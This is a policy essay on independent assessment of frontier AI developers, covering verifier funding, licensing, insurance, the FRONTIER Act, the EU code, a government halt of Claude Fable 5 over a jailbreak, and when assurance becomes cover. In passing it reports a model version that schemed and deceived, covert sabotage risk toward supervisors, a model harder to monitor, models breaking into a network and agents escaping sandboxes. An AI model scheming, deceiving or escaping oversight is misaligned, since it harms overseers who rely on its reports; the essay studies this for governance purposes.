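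Developers could fix part of the funding problem without a new law. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because neither pooled nor government funding exists yet. But in 2023 the members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropies put more than $10 million into a shared fund for outside safety research. If Anthropic put its $1 billion into a similar fund and let the trustees choose the assessors, the assessors' pay would no longer depend on Anthropic's opinion of them. Anthropic would have to accept assessors it hadn't chosen, which may be why nobody has proposed this.

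**Licensed verifiers** are central to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets". The government would set the safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one. Verifiers would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and could change them as the technology changed, without waiting for legislators. Connecticut has gone furthest in this direction, with a law passed in spring 2026 that creates a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court.

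Weil objects that developers would still look for lenient verifiers, and that the threat of losing a licence would work only if the government could tell when a verifier had been too lenient. A government with that much expertise would have less need for private verifiers. Evidence from Gujarat supports his objection, since licensed auditors there still reported that polluting factories were clean.

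Weil instead proposes **compulsory insurance**. Developers would have to insure themselves against harm they cause, and the insurer would assess them or hire someone to do it. UL began this way in 1894, backed by fire insurers who lost money when electrical wiring burned a building down. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $2 billion, and the true chance of a claim that large is 1% a year, the expected cost is $20 million a year. An insurer that trusted a lenient assessor and put the chance at 0.1% might charge $2 million and lose $18 million a year on average, so it would want a better assessor.

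The incentive fails for the worst catastrophes. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected cost to society is $500 million a year. The insurer can lose no more than $2 billion, so its expected cost is only $200,000 a year, and it has little reason to pay anyone to study the danger. Weil accepts this, and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also argues that the same precautions prevent small and large disasters, and gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example. His argument is convincing for AI agents that escape from their sandboxes, because minor escapes do happen and cost money. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because there may be no small accidents for an insurer to learn from before a very large one.

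**A supervised self-regulator** would be an industry body that set rules and assigned assessors, overseen by a government agency. Gyges writes that societies normally let industries regulate themselves only in entertainment, as with film ratings, but American stockbrokers are an exception. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, examines more than 3,000 firms and can fine them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules. An equivalent for AI would assign each developer an assessor, so developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Developers might support it, since a disaster at one company could lead to harsh laws for all of them. According to Curi, the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself.

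This would be difficult in AI because there are so few developers. The stockbrokers' regulator has enough members that it can punish one without worrying about losing its fees. An AI body with five equal members would get a fifth of its income from each, and those companies would have written the rules meant to restrain them. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would be strict reviewers, but few companies would show them unreleased models.

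**Government testing** would take the choice of assessor away from the industry. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, holds that there is no healthy market of verifiers today, so federal examiners would do all compulsory assessments at first. If enough good verifiers appeared, a developer would be examined by both the government and a licensed verifier of its choice. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign a second.

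Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controlled. ARI would limit the share of a verifier's income from any one developer, require verifiers to rotate, and restrict staff from moving between verifiers and developers. The government would always do some examinations itself, so that it could repeat the private verifiers' work. If verifiers chosen by developers passed 90% of the practices they examined and assigned verifiers passed only 60%, the regulator would have good evidence that developers were shopping for lenient verifiers.

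ARI's design comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, because it combines assignment, pooled fees and re-checks. It also addresses Weil's complaint about licensing, since the government would keep enough expertise to judge the verifiers. The main objection is that it needs a capable and fair-minded government. Federal salaries are far below what developers pay, although ARI suggests using the special hiring powers of a national laboratory. A government may also favour a company it sees as a national asset or punish one that has annoyed it. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of models on unspecified criteria.

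### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would establish a version of licensed verification nationwide. The bill divides developers by size.

The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed their own safety framework. The developer and the auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so a regulator or a court would have to decide whether a partnership like Accenture's counts.

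Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework and practices were adequate, including for models used only inside the company, and report at least every six months. The Commerce Department would issue the licences, but each developer would choose and pay its own verifier.

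The bill's publication rules are much stricter than those in the agreements of autumn 2026. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a copy, and could remove only material such as trade secrets and security details. Federal and state officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad. Under these rules, Anthropic could probably still have withheld much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's research from the public, because that evidence has commercial value, but it couldn't have withheld it from the government.

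The bill would also let the department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to Gujarat's re-checks. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a good enough fix. This would discourage leniency, but it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, making the serious ones harder for readers to find.

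Two of the bill's provisions look like mistakes. The bill treats a model as adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier hired by the developer would therefore decide, on the public's behalf, how much danger to accept in return for useful products. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and lets the department raise that figure but not lower it. As ARI points out, more efficient training methods mean that later models may match today's best with less computing power, so the threshold might need to fall.

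The bill was still in a House committee in September 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Curi found broad agreement that quick action in Washington was unlikely. Anthropic has worked on a bill of its own, and a draft leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a reworking of the FRONTIER Act, tougher on some points and softer on others. He wasn't sure it would be better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

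### The European code

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, which include biological weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to running their own tests.

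The code makes two exceptions. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to, and no more dangerous than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

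The code lets developers choose their evaluators and creates no system of licences or pooled fees. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these commitments, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act also bind companies that don't sign. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

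### Too few people

All of these designs need more qualified assessors than there are. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and six of them have access at Anthropic. Placing a team of that size at each of five developers would take 30 people, nearly the whole organisation. If each developer had teams from two assessment organisations, as the Forum's second condition implies, the total would be 60.

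Larger firms could supply more assessors, but not necessarily ones with the right skills. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect things such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Most people who know how to investigate a leading model learned to do it at a developer, and developers can pay them more to stay.

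The shortage makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, which gave METR someone who knows the company from the inside but also gave critics another connection to point to. Barring such people from assessing their former employer for two years would make METR look more independent but leave it with fewer people able to do the work. A limit on income from any one client has a similar problem. An assessor that worked only for five developers would get at least 20% of its income from one of them, however evenly it divided its time.

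The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. Very large developers would have to hire one starting a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take a client. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. If only one organisation had a licence by the deadline, every very large developer would have to hire it. Developers couldn't then shop for a lenient verifier, but the department would find it very hard to revoke the only licence.

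Funding for AI assessment is growing faster than the supply of assessors. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic plans to spend an average of nearly three times that amount each year with Accenture. Unless governments or a shared fund provide comparable sums, much of the next generation of assessors will train at Accenture, which sells Claude, in jobs that Anthropic helps pay for.

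## Have outside findings changed decisions, and should assessors be able to stop a release?

Developers have fixed many faults that outside assessors found. But in the best-documented cases, no company cancelled a release on an assessor's advice, and it is often hard to tell whether the assessor made any difference.

### Four findings

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Apollo Research test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, and released a later version in May 2025.

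Anthropic seems to have taken the advice, but it wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in the days before. They traced part of the problem to training data the company had left out by mistake. A company that finds such a mistake will usually correct it whether or not an outsider complains. The advice was also easy to follow, because Apollo had objected to an unfinished version. The harder decision was whether the finished version was good enough, and Anthropic relied mainly on its own tests to make it.

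There is better evidence of influence from ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 to operate a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed, and showed that an attacker could use them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes.

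OpenAI would presumably have fixed these flaws if it had known about them, so the institutes helped by finding them. The same two institutes tested several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits their findings with helping to strengthen those filters. In both cases the company and the assessors wanted the same thing, and neither company had to give up a product or miss an important launch date to make the repairs.

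METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report came too late to affect a release, because both were published in October 2025, five months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale. In the report, Anthropic considered whether its models might covertly undermine the people using or supervising them, and judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. The review was more useful as practice for later ones, and in a similar review in spring 2026, METR found that another Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion.

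On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported that its tests supported the "Critical" rating OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking ability. The institute tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

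The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do, but little evidence of what a customer could get the public versions to do. Both models were already in public use, so the result didn't influence OpenAI's decision to release them. It did matter to people who defend networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's report.

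The test result also surprised the institute, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. Once a model can pass an evaluator's hardest test every time, the evaluator has to build a harder one to compare the abilities of later models.

### Findings that developers ignored or didn't wait for

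These four cases are public because the developer agreed to publish them or had nothing to lose from publication. Findings that a company disputed or ignored are harder to learn about, but a few testers have described their experience. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for many leading developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

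People without Gleave's contacts may get no answer. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper told xAI he had found a way past its model's safeguards that worked for many kinds of dangerous request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Some developers also leave outsiders too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can justify a shorter schedule for tests that a machine can repeat, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought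 to test for.

Other companies released models before the public could see any assessment. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one afterwards. Outsiders therefore couldn't use either report to argue against the launch, though the models may have been tested beforehand.

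### The halt of Claude Fable 5

Outsiders have forced a leading developer to withdraw a model at least once. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against use in hacking.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards across a wide range of requests. A source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), says Anthropic also told the government several times when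 it planned to launch Fable, and the government didn't object.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way past the safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials on June 11 during a conversation about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, which he did that day.

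At 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat, according to Axios's source at the company. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check the nationality of every user, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

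The government's account is different. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously. Both accounts agree on the main point, that Anthropic wanted to keep the models running and the government stopped it.

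The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

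The flaw probably did not justify the halt. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone can use those models to check it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

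The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues for intervening. If people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, it says, the model might pose a national security risk large enough to prompt government action against any other technology. That principle is sound, and officials who feared an attack on the banks could not reasonably wait a month for a definitive study. But the argument depends on how much an attacker gains by getting past the safeguards, which seems to have been almost nothing in Amazon's demonstration.

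The halt also harmed security. The National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos, was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos two weeks later. Stokel-Walker points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (2026) that the same tool can help attackers and defenders. Defenders had to stop using it to look for holes in their own systems, while attackers could still use the weaker models that Anthropic says would have served them equally well.

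So the American government can stop a model within a day, even one that its own testers examined before launch. But it used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology and aren't designed to determine whether it is safe. No published standard specified what Anthropic had done wrong or what would put it right. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, and Sam Altman wrote that this wasn't quite the process OpenAI considered optimal. One person told Axios that the government had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

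The pressure did change Anthropic's behaviour. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and opened a channel for anyone to report a hacking-related jailbreak of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement. Its programme for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons still forbids participants from discussing what they find without its consent, even after the problem is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure rather than the size of the danger. If they are right, advice about biological risks would carry more weight if the government were known to be able to act on it.

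### Advice, escalation and veto

| Power | What happens after a serious finding | Who has the last word | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The assessor tells the developer, and sometimes the public | The developer's executives | They dispute the finding, or fix the fault too late |
| Escalation | The assessor goes over the executives' heads to the board or a government body | Directors or officials | They can't judge how serious the finding is, or have no power to act |
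| Veto | Release, use or training stops until whoever holds the veto agrees | The assessor or a regulator | The holder is mistaken, slow or open to political pressure |

Advice works well when the developer would want to fix the fault once it knew about it, as with ChatGPT Agent. It works worst when the assessor and the developer disagree about how severe a fault is, because the developer then decides who is right. Publishing the advice would help by letting customers and legislators judge the disagreement too, but many testers sign confidentiality agreements that prevent this.

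Escalation takes the disagreement to someone with less at stake. Amazon's report to the White House was an improvised example, and it went badly partly because nobody had an agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun working on a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it.

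Amazon's technique would probably have scored high on discoverability, because Anthropic described it as little more than an ordinary request to fix faults in some code. By Anthropic's account, it would have scored very low on how much it added. An official who heard only that the safeguards had been easily bypassed might reasonably have been alarmed, but with all four scores would have had a reason to ask what the other models could do before ordering anything.

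But a scale written by developers might understate the dangers of their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, notify every affected developer and the government at the same time, and allow limited time for repairs before publication. This would strengthen escalation without giving the assessor a veto. It would also protect a developer from having a competitor or investor describe its flaws to the White House in the worst light.

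A board may be no better than the executives at judging such a report, and directors who own shares have some of the same reasons to proceed. A government body has fewer of those reasons, but it needs legal power to act. Without it, officials can only advise the company or use a law made for another purpose, as they did in June.

### Amodei's plan to let the government block training

Two days before the government halted Fable, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should have legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic published a framework alongside the essay. It was modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. On the night of the halt, the company restated its support but said the power should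 come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would go further. It has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a power for government to pace the most advanced development. The government could block training it judged too risky, as well as a release. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

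A regulator with power over training could address dangers that a release veto misses. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a release veto would not have applied to them. But a training run is much harder to judge than a finished model, because testers cannot attack a model that doesn't exist yet. They have only the behaviour of earlier models, a forecast of what the new one will be able to do, and the company's plans for containing it. The regulator would therefore be more likely to stop harmless runs or allow dangerous ones than when judging finished models, unless it could also intervene during training as evidence arrived.

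The proposed wait avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to decide that a model is dangerous. It would apply to every model that is much stronger than the last and would give assessors two or three months to study the model before it began to shape its successor. The government would still have to define "much stronger", and METR's widely varying estimates of Anthropic's speed-up suggest that a company could argue about that for a long time.

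Amodei rejects a general pause because he considers it infeasible, thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. The design of a veto depends on whether the point is true. If careful companies can make the risk very small, a regulator should approve most training and look for exceptions. If nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful models safe, the regulator should refuse by default until a developer shows that it can.

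*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has taken some steps towards the plan by itself, and that the CEO's essay disclosed that the company had delayed some training. A voluntary delay shows that a company can tolerate waiting, at least for a while, but it is weak evidence that the company would obey an assessor who wanted a longer delay.

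*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic so far as chilly. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that a bill could still face resistance from the White House. Karpf objected to Amodei's September essay, arguing that nobody should entrust the head of a leading AI company with so much influence over the rules. Giving the government a veto partly answers this objection, provided that the company doesn't also write the tests.

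### OpenAI's blueprint and its deadline

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, arguing that no single company should decide the pace of AI. However, CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without its result. Khan (2026) reviews the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and concludes that the evaluation requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

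That condition could be hard to meet. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and every evaluation occupies one team for five weeks. The 20 evaluations would take 100 team-weeks, so two teams could just manage them if the releases were spread evenly. But rivals tend to launch close together. If three models arrived in the same week and the deadline was six weeks away, two teams would finish two evaluations and barely start the third. The third developer could then release its model untested without breaking any rule, which would give developers a reason to launch in busy weeks.

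Under Amodei's waiting period, a slow evaluator would have less time to study the model but the developer would still have to wait until the period ended, whereas under OpenAI's plan an evaluator that misses the deadline loses its say in the decision. A deadline does protect developers from an agency that never decides, which is a real danger when its staff is small and underpaid. Legislators could reduce that danger by letting the agency extend the deadline once, with published reasons, or by making the developer pay for extra evaluators.

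Khan finds other gaps. The blueprint never defines the "severe risk" CAISI is supposed to look for, and researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. The blueprint would also have federal rules override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before CAISI's methods existed, working state laws would disappear with nothing usable to replace them. Khan adds that with only about five leading developers, government staff might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

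An evaluator without a veto would still have some influence, because OpenAI's blueprint keeps developers liable for severe harm and rejects a blanket exemption. Victims could cite CAISI's written advice when suing a company that had ignored it. This should deter developers from risking harms they could afford to compensate, but much less from risking a pandemic.

### Would a veto only move the error?

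A veto lets an outsider correct a developer's mistakes, but the outsider will also make some. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, 4 of which are dangerous in ways the developers have missed. Suppose also that a regulator with a veto would block 3 of those 4, along with 15% of the 96 safe models, or about 14. The regulator would then block about five safe models for every dangerous one. That is an excellent tradeoff if the dangerous models could cause a pandemic and the safe ones are delayed by a month. It is a poor one if the danger resembles Amazon's jailbreak and hospitals are waiting to use the safe models to defend their networks.

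These figures assume that developers remain as careful as before. If they came to rely on the regulator and proposed 16 dangerous models instead of 4, the regulator would still catch three-quarters of them, but 4 would get through. That is as many as the developers let through before, so the public would be no safer than without the veto, and about 13 safe models would be held up. The veto would also fail to make the public safer if the regulator ran the developers' own tests, because it would probably miss the four dangerous models that the developers missed.

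Advice could in principle do better than a veto. If developers accepted every correct warning and rejected every mistaken one, they would stop the same three dangerous models without blocking any safe ones. So the choice between them depends on who is better at judging a disputed warning. The developer knows more about the model, but it also loses money by accepting the warning, and it loses more when the launch is larger. For a flaw that takes a day to fix, the developer's knowledge should count for more. When accepting the warning would mean abandoning a model that cost billions of dollars, the developer's judgement is least reliable and the case for an outside veto is strongest.

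Whoever holds a veto will have interests too. A regulator will tend to refuse too often, because it will face public hearings if a model it approved causes a disaster, while few people will hear about a useful model it delayed. A private assessor that the developer can replace will tend to refuse too rarely. An elected government may treat a company it dislikes more harshly than one it favours. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the administration halted Fable. Sacks denied any connection, but there was no published standard or record of reasons that could have settled the matter.

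An assessor with a veto shares more of the responsibility than one that only advises, because it helps to cause whatever follows from a release it could have stopped. The developer remains just as responsible as before. The assessor's added responsibility is a reason to give the veto to a publicly accountable body that gives reasons for its decisions and allows appeals. METR or Apollo Research can establish that a model deceives its supervisors, but neither has a mandate to decide how much of that risk the public should accept.

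The two jobs can be separated by letting an assessor's finding trigger a short hold, during which a public regulator must decide. For a model that hasn't yet launched, the hold should continue until the regulator answers, because nobody depends on the model and a delay does relatively little harm. For a model already in use, the hold should lapse after a few days unless the regulator confirms the danger. Under this rule, someone would still have had to examine Amazon's report urgently. But the government would have had to check the comparison with weaker models that weekend, which Anthropic had begun by the evening of the halt, and Fable's users might have waited three days instead of eighteen.

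## When does outside assurance become cover?

Outside assurance becomes cover when an assessor's approval makes people trust a model more, and so lowers the blame or scrutiny its developer faces, without making the model safer. This can happen unintentionally if an assessor writes an accurate report, the developer summarises it a little too generously, and directors who read the summary stop asking questions that might have exposed a fault. The delegation experiments suggest that the public would also judge a company less harshly if somebody else had shared its decision.

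Few assessments are only cover. Most of them probably remove some danger but reassure people more than that reduction justifies, and the excess reassurance does the harm.

### How honest work turns into cover

An assessor asks a model 200 written questions about virology, the model does badly, and the developer announces that outside experts found no serious biological risk. That claim also covers whether the model could guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work or use protein design software, but the assessor tested only its answers to written questions.

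Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure*, recommends reading safety tests as scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In her example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might make as much as before and break it down faster. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly calls for the claim, the test, and the evidence that the test supports the claim. The virology announcement lacks the evidence connecting the questions to the verdict.

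Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors, and that companies often advertise it when they launch a product. They also report that some critics call it "security theater". A customer who learns only that a red team tested a model doesn't know who attacked it, for how long, or what the contract put off limits.

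The word "independent" can mislead in the same way. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's terms for independent evaluations, includes a check on evaluators' employment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be considering an offer from the company it is evaluating. The Forum could close that gap by rewriting a clause but, as he also points out, it can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back.

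Outside assurance can also become cover when the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, however much the assessor saw. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. The companies' September promises were about access, but a reader needs findings that would have been different if the company had been unsafe.

A reader might think there is a 20% chance that a developer's precautions are inadequate. One assessor spends six months inside the company and reads whatever it likes. It has no agreed way of judging what it reads, so it would write a favourable report on 90% of companies with adequate precautions and 80% of those without. Its favourable report should lower the reader's estimate only to about 18%. Another assessor spends two days on a test that 90% of companies with adequate precautions pass, but only 10% of those without. A pass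 should lower the reader's estimate from 20% to less than 3%.

In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. But he warns that auditors who go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors can therefore become lenient through the same conversations that inform their assessments.

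An outside check may also make people inside the company less careful. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's 2004 explanation of how adding guards to a nuclear plant could make it less secure. The new guards may share the old ones' weaknesses, every guard may shirk because others are watching, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Norman's own example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, though more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects a smaller group would have been more likely to notice the error. At an AI developer, a safety team might test its monitors less thoroughly because METR will examine them next month, or executives might approve a riskier training run because assessors are in the building.

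Gabriel Alfour argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities*, which summarises his argument, adds that no meaningful regulation would yet halt a model because of an evaluation. That claim is too strong now that the European Commission can enforce the AI Act and the American government has halted Claude Fable 5. Still, Fable's halt followed a private conversation at the White House rather than a rule about test results.

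GPT-6 Astra is a less clear case. The Stack reported that UK AISI found the model harder to monitor than its predecessors, and that OpenAI published the finding in the model's documentation and went ahead with the launch. OpenAI did not hide the unwelcome result, and Britain's AI minister drew attention to it. But unless someone decides beforehand how opaque a model may be, a developer can disclose a finding like this at every launch without ever delaying one.

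### What an assessor adds to a 2% risk

An invented example shows how much these problems matter. A new model has a 2% chance of being unsafe. The company's own tests miss 40% of unsafe models, so the company has a 0.8% chance of releasing an unsafe one. It then hires an assessor who misses 50% of unsafe models.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of releasing an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests alone | 2% × 0.4 | 0.8% |
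| The assessor's mistakes are independent of the company's | 2% × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.4% |
| The assessor misses everything the company missed | 2% × 0.4 × 1 | 0.8% |
| The company relaxes and misses 80% | 2% × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.8% |
| The company asks three independent assessors and uses one pass | 2% × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5³) | 0.7% |
| The company overrides half of the assessor's warnings | 2% × 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) | 0.6% |

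If the assessor shares the company's blind spots, or the company relaxes this much, the assessment is only cover and does not reduce the risk. People who hear that an independent assessor approved the model may still believe the risk has halved. A company that relaxed and also shopped among three assessors would have a risk of 1.4% (2% × 0.8 × 0.875), which is higher than if it had tested alone.

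In all of these cases, the chance of releasing an unsafe model is *p* × *c* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *w*]. Here *p* is the chance that the model is unsafe, *c* is the share of unsafe models the company misses, *a* is the share of those that the assessor also misses, and *w* is the share of correct warnings the company overrides. Because *a* depends on which faults got past the company, an assessor with an excellent general record can still be useless. If the company is good at finding jailbreaks but bad at noticing deception, an assessor whose strength is also finding jailbreaks adds almost nothing.

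Experiments suggest that checkers often share blind spots. Two people who each find 70% of faults would together find 91% if they worked independently, but Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, notes that people doing the same check rarely work independently. Even people who work separately may make related mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, studied 27 versions of a program that people at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard for everyone. Outside assessors and developers' safety teams draw on the same small field and many of the same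 published methods, so they probably find the same things hard.

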